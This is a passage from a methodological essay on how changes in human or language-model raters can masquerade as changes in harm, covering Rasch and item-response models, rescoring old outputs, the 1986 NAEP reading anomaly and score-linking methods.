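A question shows differential item functioning when texts with the same latent harm level tend to get different answers to it in two groups or periods. A simple test is to match texts on their answers to the other rubric questions, then compare answers to the suspect question within each matched set. The cells in this invented example show how many texts each judge marked as containing an insult.

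| Score on the other questions | 2025, old judge | 2026, new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 of 800 (10%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| High | 140 of 200 (70%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| All texts | 220 of 1,000 (22%) | 230 of 1,000 (23%) |

Among texts with similar answers to the other questions, the new judge finds fewer insults than the old one. But the share of high-scoring texts has doubled, so the overall rate barely moves, and a developer monitoring only that rate would see no problem.

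The Mantel–Haenszel method combines the matched groups into one odds ratio:

OR = Σ(A·D/N) / Σ(B·C/N)

In each matched group, A and B are the numbers of texts the new judge labels yes and no, C and D are the same counts for the old judge, and N is the total. A ratio of 1 means no difference between the judges. Here the ratio is 0.45, so the new judge's odds of detecting an insult are less than half the old judge's for comparable texts.

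Logistic regression does the same job without dividing texts into groups:

log-odds of a yes = a + b·m + c·g + d·m·g

Here m is the matching score, and g is 0 for the old period and 1 for the new one. If c differs from zero and d does not, the question has become stricter or more lenient by the same amount, in log-odds, at every level of harm. If d differs from zero, the change depends on how harmful the text is. For example, a judge might have become more lenient about mild insults but stricter about vicious ones. The Mantel–Haenszel ratio could miss this because the two changes might cancel out.

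Both methods match texts on a score that contains errors, which can produce false alarms. For example, Sunkavalli found that language-model judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays an average of 62 points higher than human markers did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. But some essays were in the top fifth only because a human marker had been generous, so almost any second marker would have scored them lower. Each English essay had marks from two people, so Sunkavalli grouped those essays by one person's marks and compared the judges' scores with the other person's. Only two of the four sets then showed the pattern.

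Item response models estimate each text's latent harm level instead of matching texts on a raw score. At the same time, they estimate a curve for each question that gives the probability of a yes at each level of harm. If the curve moves sideways between periods, a yes has become more or less likely for texts at the same level of harm. If it flattens, the question separates harmful from harmless texts less sharply than before.

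An analyst can still compare two periods when one question is faulty. Under partial invariance, the analyst lets the faulty question's values differ between periods, holds the other questions' values equal, and estimates the trend from those other questions. In the earlier example with the new judge, the analyst would set aside the insult question and correctly find from the contempt and threat questions that harm had not changed.

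The method depends on choosing the right questions to trust. The same 2026 answers (2.40, 2.10 and 1.20) would appear if harm had really fallen by 0.6, the insult question had stayed the same, and the judge had become harsher by 0.48 points on contempt and 0.30 on threats. Two changes that happen to cancel a real improvement are less plausible than one change, but an analyst cannot rule them out from the scores alone and needs outside evidence, such as a record of which parts of the rubric the developer rewrote.

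### Separating strict raters from harmful texts

A factor model with one judge per period has no separate place for the judge's severity. The many-facet Rasch model, which testing specialists use for essays and oral exams, adds one. Each answer is a category, such as 0 for no disrespect up to 4 for extreme disrespect, and the model gives the log-odds of category k over the category just below it:

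log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ + α − δ − κ_k

Here θ is the text's harm level and α is the rater's severity. The difficulty δ is higher for questions that only extreme texts trigger, and κ_k is the extra step needed to reach category k. Yes-or-no questions don't need κ. If a text has θ = 1 and the rater has α = 0, a question about insults with δ = −1 has log-odds of 2, or an 88% chance of a yes. A question about genocide with δ = 3 has log-odds of −2, or a 12% chance. With a rater at α = 1, the chances for the same two questions rise to 95% and 27%.

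In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) used this model to build a continuous scale of hate speech. The scale runs from support for genocide through dehumanisation, hostility, bias and neutral speech to counterspeech and messages of support. They collected 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Then 11,143 annotators in the United States answered ten questions, on topics such as respect, insult, violence and genocide, about each comment they received.

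(Kennedy and colleagues subtract the severity term instead of adding it, so an annotator with a high "severity" in their paper gives fewer hateful ratings. The plus sign in the equation above keeps to the usual sense in harm scoring, where a severe rater finds more harm.)

An annotator who gives low ratings may be lenient or may have received mild comments. To tell which, the team gave every annotator 20 ordinary comments and six reference comments that spanned the range of hatefulness. Four annotators rated each ordinary comment. These overlaps linked all the annotators, so the team could use the model to compare any two through a chain of shared comments, even if they had none in common. The team also used the model's fit statistics to remove annotators whose answers looked careless.

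The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness, and the estimates of annotators' severity were equally reliable. Most projects measure the quality of their labels by how often annotators agree, but a Rasch model requires each annotator to be consistent, so a strict annotator and a lenient one can disagree about most comments and both provide useful data. Kennedy and colleagues add that reliability does not rule out bias, because annotators can agree on a biased assessment.

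*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (2022), a companion paper, describes classifiers that take an annotator's strictness as an input and predict how a person that strict would rate a comment. In principle, a developer could report every year's harm scores at one fixed strictness. But the annotators did all their work in less than six weeks in 2019, so the project shows how to separate differences between raters from differences between texts only within one period. Extending its scale to 2026 would require something that links the two dates.

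### Why a uniform shift cannot be identified

The need for a link follows from the algebra of the model. Suppose an old judge with severity α₁ scores only the 2025 texts, and a new judge with severity α₂ scores only the 2026 texts. Choose any number c, add it to the harm level of every 2026 text and subtract it from the new judge's severity:

(θ + c) + (α₂ − c) − δ − κ_k = θ + α₂ − δ − κ_k

The c cancels, so every possible answer keeps the same probability for every text and question. Both sets of values fit any data equally well, so more texts of the same kind would not help us choose between them. Kennedy and colleagues subtract severity in their notation, so the same proof there requires adding c to both the harm levels and the severity.

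The effect on a trend can be large. Suppose the flag rate for a group of equally harmful texts falls from 11.9% to 4.7%, a drop of 1 in log-odds. Each row of this table fully explains the drop.

| Change in harm level | Change in judge's severity | Flag rate in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 0 | −1.0 | 4.7% |
| +0.5 | −1.5 | 4.7% |

The factor model has the same gap, because raising θ by c for every text and lowering each intercept by λc leaves all the predicted answers unchanged. If the new judge in the earlier example had become more lenient by 0.60 points on insults, 0.48 on contempt and 0.30 on threats, its scores would have been the same as if harm had really fallen, and it would have passed every test of invariance.

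An analyst can estimate a uniform shift only by assuming that something stayed fixed, such as one rater's severity, the harm levels of a set of texts, or the standard of a group of human annotators. Each assumption can be wrong; for example, people may come to find an old comment more offensive.

A statistical model needs a zero point, so if the analyst does not choose an assumption of this kind, the software's default supplies one and may give no warning. Setting the average harm of the texts to zero in each year treats harm as unchanged, which removes the trend. If the default instead sets the judges' average severity to zero in each year, it treats severity as unchanged, and all drift in the judges appears as a trend in harm.

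Differences between judges that score the same texts do not have this problem. When Sunkavalli set the zero at the judges' own average instead of the human marks, the twelve judges stayed in the same order, and the gap between the most lenient and the harshest was still 219 points. Only the claim that a particular judge is stricter than people depends on the human marks.

### Annotators who are stricter about some targets

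The Rasch model gives each rater one severity across all texts and questions, but people are rarely that consistent. In *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) reanalysed Kennedy and colleagues' data to test whether annotators' severity depended on the group a comment targeted. The dataset suits this test because it records both the annotators' identities and the groups targeted in each comment.

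They used separate measurements, interactions for individual annotators, and interactions for groups of annotators. An interaction is an extra term in the model that applies only to a particular pairing, such as Black annotators rating comments about Black people. After they controlled for how hateful the comments were, they found that annotators tended to rate comments about their own racial group as more hateful.

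Sachdeva and colleagues call this sensitivity and avoid the word "bias", which would imply that these annotators depart from a correct rating. People in the targeted group may recognise insults that others miss. Either way, the make-up of the annotator pool affects the result. Suppose members of a targeted group would call 60% of a set of comments hateful and other people 45%. If members grow from 10% to 30% of the annotators, the share of hateful labels rises from 46.5% to 49.5% for the same comments. A single correction for severity would adjust the scores of comments about every group to account for that increase, including groups for which nothing had changed.

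A developer that recruits new annotators every year to check its harm rater could therefore introduce a trend just by changing annotators. Sachdeva and colleagues also warn that even if annotators agree at one time, later annotators may read the question differently, so the "ground truth" may be stable only over short periods.

### Testing language-model judges

Researchers have begun to apply parts of this toolkit to language-model judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes checking a judge in two phases. The evaluator first rewords the judge's prompt to see whether the judge still measures consistently, which requires no human labels, and compares the judge with people only if it passes. This order also makes sense for comparisons over time, because if a judge's scores depend on the wording of its prompt, its scores from two dates are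 unlikely to be comparable.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits separate many-facet Rasch models to human and language-model ratings of text summaries. Comparing the results can show whether people and language models rank the summaries similarly. But each Rasch model has its own zero, so the average quality estimates are not comparable without a further link between the scales. An analyst who fitted a separate model to each year's harm scores would likewise need such a link to compare averages across years.

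Sunkavalli analysed language models and people together and tested whether each judge's severity carried over from the Brazilian essays to the English ones. Relative to human marks, judges' severity shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations, and the test flagged five of the eleven judges. The two sets of essays differed in language, genre and scoring scale, among other things, so the cause is unclear. On the Brazilian essays alone, replacing five separate marks with a single overall mark shifted severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, depending on the judge. A harm evaluator who rewrites a rubric should therefore not assume that the judge's old severity estimate still applies.

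The same study found that the judges' answers violated an assumption of the Rasch model, which is that answers to different questions are independent once the analyst accounts for the text's level and the rater's severity. The answers were too similar, probably because a judge's good overall impression of an essay raises its marks on every question, an effect testing specialists call halo. Sunkavalli therefore treated the Rasch model as a description and checked its conclusions about severity against plain averages.

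Halo would be a serious obstacle in a harm evaluation. If a new judge rated insults more leniently and that leniency carried over to its ratings of contempt and threats, all three scores would fall, as they would if the text were less harmful. Asking each question in a separate call may help. When Sunkavalli did this with six low-cost judges, the median correlation due to halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

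A judge may pass every test of invariance and still be poor at its job. One that ignored the text and always answered 3 would have a loading of zero in both periods. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets two requirements. A judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant property unchanged, and change it when a small edit alters that property. Judges that did well on the first requirement averaged 0.945 on it but only 0.319 on the second. For a harm rater, this would mean testing both a rewording that keeps a threat intact and a one-word edit that turns the threat into a joke.

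### Whether toxicity is a single trait

All these models place texts on one line from less to more harmful, but many researchers doubt that harm has only one dimension. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, argue that a yes-or-no label oversimplifies hate speech. They gathered 98 definitions, interviewed seven researchers, and had ten experts sort the themes into eight facets, including the speaker, the target, the intention and the impact. They then asked 170 annotators detailed questions about one hateful post and one neutral one, and found differences related to the annotators' age and personality.

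Two posts are enough to show that people judge hate speech along several dimensions, but not how those dimensions vary across thousands of texts. Kennedy and colleagues have better data on this. All ten of their questions correlated positively with one another, as a common trait would produce. But the correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.93, and the highest was between violence and genocide, which overlap almost by definition.

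The team deliberately included many comments that looked very hateful or supportive, which probably strengthened these correlations, because questions tend to correlate more when a sample contains both extremes. A modern chatbot's outputs are mostly polite, so they might fit a single scale less well. High reliability does not show that the questions measure a single trait, since a test that mixes two traits can still give repeatable totals.

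Even when one instrument forms a single scale, another may measure something different. Perspective's toxicity scores correlated at 0.66 with Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech scale, compared with 0.84 for the best classifier the team trained on its own data. That training gave the classifier an advantage, but toxicity and hate speech are also different constructs. Perspective was designed to recognise rudeness, so a neutral comment and a supportive message should both score near zero on toxicity, even though they fall at different points on the hate speech scale.

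One option is to measure each kind of harm separately, as MLCommons does when it scores a response for its acceptance of harmful behaviour and for the practical help it gives. Each score then needs its own invariance test, and therefore several questions. Another option is to treat overall harm as an index, like the cost of living. A company could add up insults and dangerous instructions even if they don't share a cause, just as a price index combines rent and food prices that don't rise together. The company would have to state the weights and keep them fixed. A factor model of the total would no longer apply, but the invariance tests would still work on any component that behaves as a single trait.

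The objection matters most when an analyst has to interpret a failed test. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to stop insulting people. The insult score falls while contempt and threats stay the same, as in the earlier example where only the judge had changed. A test would find differential item functioning in both cases, but an analyst who dropped the insult question would discard the one real improvement in the first case. The analyst can tell the two cases apart only by having both judges score the same texts.

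## Rescoring old outputs to separate real change from rater change

The most direct way to tell a change in the rater from a change in harm is to have the old and new raters score some of the same outputs. American testing officials learned the value of this overlap in 1986, when scores fell sharply on a national reading test they had changed, and they could not tell how much of the fall was due to the changes.

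### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils to track what they know. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) ran it under a government contract. In 1986, the average reading score of 17-year-olds fell so far below the 1984 level that officials did not believe it. Nine-year-olds' scores fell less, and 13-year-olds' rose slightly. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported that officials checked other reading tests and found no similar decline. NAEP's results in other subjects looked normal, so ETS held back the reading results and investigated.

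Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They thought changes to the assessment might have caused the fall in reading scores, but could not estimate the size of the effect from their data.

A panel of 15 experts, led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University, also concluded that the changes were the most likely cause. Pupils had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier than in 1984 and had answered more background questions, which may have hurt weaker readers most. The panel added that the 1984 average might have been unusually high, because stricter graduation rules may have led more weak students to drop out. Jeanne Chall, a reading specialist at Harvard, disagreed, arguing that the fall was real and that a shift away from phonics may have harmed low-achieving 9-year-olds. Haertel replied that curricula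 do not change that fast (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP’s ‘Anomaly’ Blamed on Changes In Test’s Design*).

To settle the question, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of pupils in 1988. Testing specialists call this a bridge study. If comparable groups take the two versions in the same year, any difference in their scores beyond chance must come from the versions.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), published by ETS, found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and recovered by 1988, according to Rothman's *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (1990). The apparent fall was much larger, probably because pupils met the 1984 questions in a different context in 1986. The researchers drew a rule from the episode: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." Chall was right that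 there had been some real decline, but a recovery within two years does not fit her explanation well.

Haertel (2016), in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*, attributes much of the problem to questions that had changed position in the test booklets or appeared alongside different questions. He adds that the full explanation may never be known.

NAEP followed the rule by keeping a separate long-term assessment with almost unchanged questions and procedures. But an unchanged question can still measure something different over time. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a science question about acid rain that became easier, presumably because the news covered the subject more. By 2004, so much of the science material was out of date that NAEP's governing board suspended the science trend.

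The reading and mathematics tests also needed updating in 2004, so NAEP ran the old and new procedures side by side. The results differed by only a few points, and NAEP continued the trend lines for both subjects. A developer who revises a set of harm prompts can make the same comparison by running one model on both sets and scoring all the answers with one rater. This is easier than testing pupils, because if each conversation starts afresh, the first set of prompts cannot affect the model's answers to the second.

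### How examiners rescore old answers

Examiners can change as well as questions, so testing agencies use trend scoring, in which current examiners rescore a sample of earlier answers. NAEP's electronic system shows examiners a pool of answers from a previous assessment, and staff compare the new scores with the original ones. For example, examiners in 2020 rescored 9-year-olds' reading answers from 2012, as listed in NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. Because the answers had not changed, a consistent difference in scores would have to come from the scoring.

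Two examiners working in the same year also disagree sometimes, so NAEP uses their level of agreement as a baseline. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) expects agreement between years to be within 8 percent of the earlier year's agreement between examiners on questions worth two or three points, and within 10 percent on questions worth four to six.

Agreement alone doesn't show that harm scores are comparable, because it ignores the direction of disagreements. Suppose the old rater reverses 10% of its own verdicts on a second pass, half in each direction, so its flag rate stays the same. A new rater might also agree with the old one on 90% of texts but disagree only by clearing texts the old one flagged, which would make its flag rate ten percentage points lower.

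### Scoring both sets of outputs with both raters

In trend scoring, new examiners score old answers. A developer using automated raters can often also do the reverse and have the old rater score new outputs, by rerunning a saved copy of the classifier. An exam board would have to call back its former examiners, whose standards may have changed since.

Suppose a developer reported a flag rate of 6.0% for last year's model and 3.0% for this year's, having replaced the rater in between. Scoring both sets of outputs with both raters gives four flag rates:

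| | Old rater | New rater |
|---|---|---|
| Old outputs | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| New outputs | 5.0% | 3.0% |

The published trend compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, a fall of 3.0 percentage points. There are two ways to divide that fall between the rater and the model:

| Order of the changes | Due to the rater | Due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Rater first, then model (6.0 → 3.5 → 3.0) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
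| Model first, then rater (6.0 → 5.0 → 3.0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |

In either order, the rater accounts for most of the fall. The answers differ by 0.5 points because the new rater lowers the flag rate by 2.5 points on the old outputs but by only 2.0 on the new ones. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning the effect of one change depends on the other. The rater's effect on the old outputs (2.5) plus the model's effect under the old rater (1.0) is 3.5, and subtracting the interaction (0.5) gives the published fall of 3.0 points.

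An interaction can arise even if each rater treats both sets of outputs consistently. By the first section's identity, q = f + p·(s − f), the change in the flag rate q equals the change in the true rate p multiplied by s − f. Suppose the true rate fell from 4% to 2.75%, and s − f was 0.8 for the old rater and 0.4 for the new one. The old rater would show a fall of 1.0 percentage points and the new one 0.5, while the real fall was 1.25.

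The size of the interaction also depends on the units. In relative terms, the model's flag rate fell 17% under the old rater and 14% under the new one, so the two raters nearly agree. The published figures suggest a 50% fall.

Averaging the two orders attributes 2.25 points to the rater and 0.75 to the model. This is a reasonable convention, but there is no particular reason to think it gives the correct split. A developer would do better to publish all four flag rates and say that the model's flag rate fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points, depending on the rater.

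Both figures also have sampling error, which is usually larger for the model's effect. With 2,000 outputs from each model, the new rater would flag 70 of the old model's outputs and 60 of the new model's. If the outputs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the model's effect runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 0.6. The rater's effect is easier to estimate because both raters score the same texts. If the new rater cleared 60 of the 120 old outputs that the old rater had flagged, and flagged 10 that the old rater had cleared, the interval for its effect would be a fall of 1.7 to 3.3 points. The developer could be confident that the new rater was more lenient but would not know whether the model had improved.

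### When the old rater no longer exists

A developer who has lost the old rater can still compare the two models if the old outputs and their scores survive. Scoring the old outputs with the new rater fills in every cell except the old rater's score for the new outputs. In the example, the developer could report that the model's flag rate fell by 0.5 points according to the new rater, and that the new rater scored the old outputs 2.5 points lower than the old rater had. Without the missing cell, the developer could not calculate the interaction, and so could not tell that the fall would have been 1.0 points with the old rater.

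If the old rater is about to become unavailable, as Perspective is, the developer can get the missing scores by running it on the new model's outputs first.

If the old outputs are missing but the old rater still runs, it can score the new outputs, which gives the 1.0-point fall. If both are gone, only the published 6.0% and 3.0% remain, and no one can tell from them how much of the drop came from the rater and how much from the model. It is then more honest to start a new trend line, as NAEP did when its writing test moved to computers in 2011.

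After the rater has changed several times, the newest one should rescore the outputs from every period, if they are available. If only neighbouring years are compared and the differences are added together, the errors in those differences add up too.

### How much rescoring improved exam comparisons

The best evidence that rescoring matters comes from exams marked by people. Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, studied an American licensing test for new educators. Multiple-choice questions made up 70% of the total score and written answers the rest. ETS had reused two complete versions of the test, so the researchers could compare earlier and later candidates on identical questions. For each version, later examiners rescored the written answers of just over 500 earlier candidates, mixed in with the new ones.

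| Average total score | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier candidates, original scoring | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| Earlier candidates, rescored | 84.3 | 82.0 |
| Later candidates | 83.8 | 82.9 |

On version A, the later candidates appear to have done 1.4 points worse than the earlier ones, but rescoring reduces the gap to 0.5. On version B, they appear to have done 1.7 points better, and rescoring reduces that gap to 0.9. The later examiners were stricter on version A and more lenient on version B, so a correction estimated from version A would have made the comparison on version B less accurate.

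The study then measured equating error, the typical distance between a converted score and the score from a benchmark method, which was full rescoring by two examiners. ETS usually considers an error above half a point large for this test. Without rescoring, the error was 0.91 points on version A and 0.75 on version B. Using only the multiple-choice questions to compare the groups required no examiners, but still left errors of 0.73 to 0.93 points. Rescoring by a single examiner reduced the error to between 0.27 and 0.41 points.

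These results favour rescoring partly because the benchmark was itself a form of rescoring. They show that one examiner can closely reproduce the scoring of two, but not that the two examiners' scoring is correct. The practical effect was also modest, as every method gave at least 97% of candidates the same pass or fail result as the benchmark. Liao and colleagues caution that several shifts in the same direction could matter more than one.

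Rescoring by a single examiner also made converted scores slightly too high for weak candidates and too low for strong ones. The researchers attribute this to a difference in procedure. An expert settled the score when two examiners disagreed widely, which could not happen with only one examiner. A harm evaluator who normally uses a panel of judges should therefore use the whole panel to rescore old outputs.

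Rescoring matters more when a larger part of the result depends on judgement, and in most harm evaluations the entire result depends on the rater's judgement. Liao and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment by Sooyeon Kim, Michael Walker and Frederick McHale in which written answers made up two thirds of the total score. Relying on multiple-choice questions alone produced about three times as much error as including rescored written answers.

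Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found that comparing scores from groups of candidates with equivalent ability produced a similar level of error to rescoring. Applying this alternative to harm would require two sets of outputs known to be equally harmful, which could be obtained, for example, by randomly dividing one model's outputs between the old and new raters. But if both raters are available, having them score the same outputs gives a more precise comparison.

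### How the choice of sample can create drift

Human rescoring is expensive, so testing agencies rescore only some answers. They often include extra answers with rare scores, because a random sample might contain too few to check whether examiners apply that part of the scoring guide correctly. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that adding these answers can make examiners look stricter or more lenient than before when their scoring has not changed.

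The example uses 100 answers, each scored 1 or 2. When rescored, each answer is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2, whatever its first score. The rows differ only in how many answers with each first score the agency selected.

| Answers selected | Original average | After rescoring | Average after rescoring | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | None |
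| 10 ones, 90 twos | 1.9 | 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 0.4 lower |
| 80 ones, 20 twos | 1.2 | 50 ones, 50 twos | 1.5 | 0.3 higher |

The changes in the last two rows are highly significant under a standard test for paired scores, although the examiners behave identically in all three rows. The test assumes that the mix of original scores arose by chance, but the agency chose it.

Few raters are as random as this, but any inconsistent rater can cause the same problem. Suppose a harm rater flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and on a second pass clears 100 of those 500 and flags 100 others, so its flag rate stays at 5%. If a developer had rescored only a balanced sample of 200 flagged and 200 unflagged outputs, the rater would have flagged about 160 of the first group and 2 of the second, and the number of flags would have fallen from 200 to about 162. The rater would appear 19% more lenient even though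 it had not changed.

Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy is to compare like with like. The evaluator groups the outputs by their original score, and uses a second set of scores from the original period to measure how much the scores in each group would have changed anyway. In this example, a new rater replaces the old one:

| Original verdict | Share of all outputs | Flagged by the old rater's second pass | Flagged by the new rater |
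|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5% | 80% | 60% |
| Not flagged | 95% | 1.05% | 0.5% |

The new rater flags 20 points fewer in the first row and 0.55 points fewer in the second. Weighting these differences by each group's share of all outputs gives 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 0.55, or about 1.5 points. The new rater would therefore flag about 3.5% of outputs instead of 5%, however many outputs of each kind the developer chose to rescore.

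To test whether such a difference could be due to chance, the researchers' best-performing statistic uses the same weights:

E = Σ w·(x − y) / √(Σ w²·v)

For each original score, w is its share of all the original scores, x is the average second score from the original period, y is the average new score, and v is the squared standard error of x − y. Without drift, E approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about ±2 suggests that the scoring has changed.

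In a large simulation, the usual paired tests raised far too many false alarms with balanced samples, and generally too many with mixed ones. They were reliable only when the sample had the same mix of scores as the original answers. The new statistics gave false alarms about 1% to 2% of the time on average with every sampling plan, and still detected most real drift. The simulated scores were tidier than real ones, but the researchers say the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another.

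A classifier that always gives the same text the same score doesn't need to be run twice, but the sampling weights still matter. If the sample is balanced across the old scores, a replacement that makes different mistakes can look more lenient than it is. This probably happened with the later version of Perspective on RealToxicityPrompts.

Automated rescoring is often cheap enough that the developer can avoid the problem by rescoring every output or a simple random sample. For rare harms, a random sample might contain only a handful of flagged outputs, so the developer can include extra flagged outputs and apply the weights.

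### What developers need to keep

A developer can rescore old outputs only if it saved them. Running the old model again is a poor substitute because it may give different answers.

The outputs alone are not enough. A useful record also includes:

- the full prompt, with any standing instructions and earlier turns of the conversation, because "Yes, that would work" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question;
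- the model's version and settings, including its randomness setting and the number of answers per prompt;
- the rater's version, instructions, settings and threshold, along with its raw reply and the date;
- the order and grouping of the texts, if the rater scored several at once.

The list should include the order because of what happened in 1986. A judge that reads ten texts together may score a mild insult differently after nine threats than after nine recipes, so a developer who changes the grouping could mistake this context effect for rater drift.

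If a company deletes an old model's most harmful outputs for legal or privacy reasons, rescoring the rest will make the model look safer than it was. If the company keeps the original scores of the deleted outputs, it can at least count how many flagged texts are missing.

### Why two raters can agree and both be wrong

Rescoring shows how two raters differ, but not which of them is right. The four flag rates from the earlier example could occur whether harm stayed the same or doubled, as the table below shows. Figures in brackets are the percentage of harmful outputs that the rater catches. All other figures are percentages of all outputs.

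| | Old outputs | New outputs if harm is unchanged | New outputs if harm doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Old rater: harmful and flagged | 1.6 (80%) | 1.6 (80%) | 1.6 (40%) |
| Old rater: false alarms | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| **Old rater: flag rate** | **6.0** | **5.0** | **5.0** |
| New rater: harmful and flagged | 1.4 (70%) | 1.4 (70%) | 1.4 (35%) |
| New rater: false alarms | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
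| **New rater: flag rate** | **3.5** | **3.0** | **3.0** |

The raters might produce fewer false alarms because the new model no longer repeats offensive words when it refuses a request. Harm might also double unnoticed if the new model uses coded insults that neither rater detects. Both raters' scores show an improvement in each case, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model has become safer, especially if they were trained on similar data.

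A current rater can also mis-score old text, as Perspective may have done with outdated insults on Usenet. Such errors do not cancel out when the same rater scores both periods, because they affect one period more than the other. The risk is probably small for chatbot outputs written a year apart and much larger for forum posts written decades apart.

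## Converting scores from an old rater to a new one

A developer who kept last year's scores or flag rate but not the outputs has nothing to rescore. The developer can instead estimate a link, a rule that matches each score from the old rater to the corresponding score from the new one, and use it to continue the old series. Estimating the link requires texts scored by both raters, but these don't have to be last year's outputs.

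Testing agencies convert scores whenever they print a new version of an exam, because no two versions are exactly as hard as each other. The same methods apply to harm raters if each text is treated as a pupil and each rater as a version of the exam.

### Collecting the scores

Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, describes three ways to collect the data.

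| Design | Old rater scores | New rater scores | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same texts | One sample | The same sample | Both raters must be running |
| Random samples | A random half of the texts | The other half | Needs many more texts |
| Shared anchor | Last year's outputs | This year's outputs | Needs a third measure and strong assumptions |

Having both raters score the same texts is usually the best choice. Exam boards often avoid giving pupils both versions of a test because pupils get tired or learn from the first one, but scoring a text doesn't change it. When cost or privacy rules prevent a developer from sending every text to both raters, it is useful to give each rater a separate random sample. For example, a forum might randomly send half its comments to each rater during a changeover. But if the two raters' scores correlate at 0.9, separate samples can require almost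 eight times as many texts per rater to match the precision of scoring the same texts.

The anchor design is for cases where no text has scores from both raters. In an exam, the anchor is a set of questions that appears in both versions. For harm raters, it could be a frozen copy of an open classifier that scores both years' outputs. (If both raters score a fixed anchor set of texts, that is just a small version of the same-texts design.)

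Suppose the old rater gave last year's outputs an average of 0.30, and the new rater gives this year's outputs an average of 0.22. On the same two sets of outputs, the frozen classifier's average fell from 0.28 to 0.24. If a point on the classifier's scale equals a point on each rater's scale, half of the 0.08 drop seems to have come from milder texts and half from a more lenient rater. Kolen warns that a similar calculation for exams is a considerable oversimplification.

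A more careful analyst could chain two links, using this year's texts to convert the new rater's scores to the classifier's scale, and then last year's texts to convert those to the old rater's scale. Or the analyst could use the classifier's scores to estimate how each rater would have scored the texts it didn't score. According to *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025), chaining is less biased when the two groups differ a lot, while estimating the missing scores is more precise when the groups are similar. Both methods assume that some relationship between the classifier's scores and each rater's scores stayed the same from one year to the next, and nobody can check this without the missing scores.

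The third measure also needs to cover the same mix of harms as the raters. Kolen gives an example with two equally able groups of pupils. One group answers 70% of the first type of question correctly and 80% of the second, and the other group does the reverse. If three quarters of the anchor questions are of the first type, the groups score 72.5% and 77.5% on those questions, a five-point gap, even though they score the same on the full exam. A frozen classifier that reacts mainly to swearing would similarly distort a comparison between a chatbot that swears and one that makes threats.

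### Mean, linear and equipercentile links

Suppose both raters have scored the same large sample of texts. The old rater's scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the new rater's have a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.16.

Mean linking adds the difference between the means, 0.08, to every new score, so a new score of 0.50 becomes 0.58. This assumes that the new rater scores lower than the old one by the same amount at every level of harm.

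Linear linking also matches the spread of the scores. It treats two scores as equivalent if they are the same number of standard deviations from their means:

old score = 0.30 + (0.20 / 0.16) × (new score − 0.22)

A new score of 0.50 is 1.75 standard deviations above the new rater's mean. The same distance above the old rater's mean is 0.30 + 1.75 × 0.20, or 0.65.

Reversing the formula converts an old threshold to the new rater's scale. An old threshold of 0.50 is one standard deviation above the old mean, so the equivalent new threshold is one standard deviation above the new mean, or 0.22 + 0.16 = 0.38. A developer who has only a published flag rate can continue the series by moving the threshold, without converting individual scores. If the threshold stayed at 0.50 and the scores were normally distributed, the flag rate for the same texts would fall from about 16% to 4%, a false improvement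 caused by the change of rater.

Ordinary regression, which would predict the old score from the new one, is the wrong tool for continuing a flag rate because it pulls predictions toward the mean unless the raters correlate perfectly. With a correlation of 0.8, it would convert a new score of 0.50 to 0.58 instead of 0.65. The converted scores would have a standard deviation of 0.16 instead of 0.20, and about 11% of them would be above 0.50 instead of 16%. Regression does give the best guess of how the old rater would have scored one particular text.

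Equipercentile linking does not require a straight-line relationship between the two scales. It treats two scores as equivalent if the same share of texts falls below each. This invented example uses 1,000 texts that both raters scored. The last column shows the linear link for comparison.

| Number of texts at or above the score | Old rater's score | New rater's score | Linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
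| 400 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

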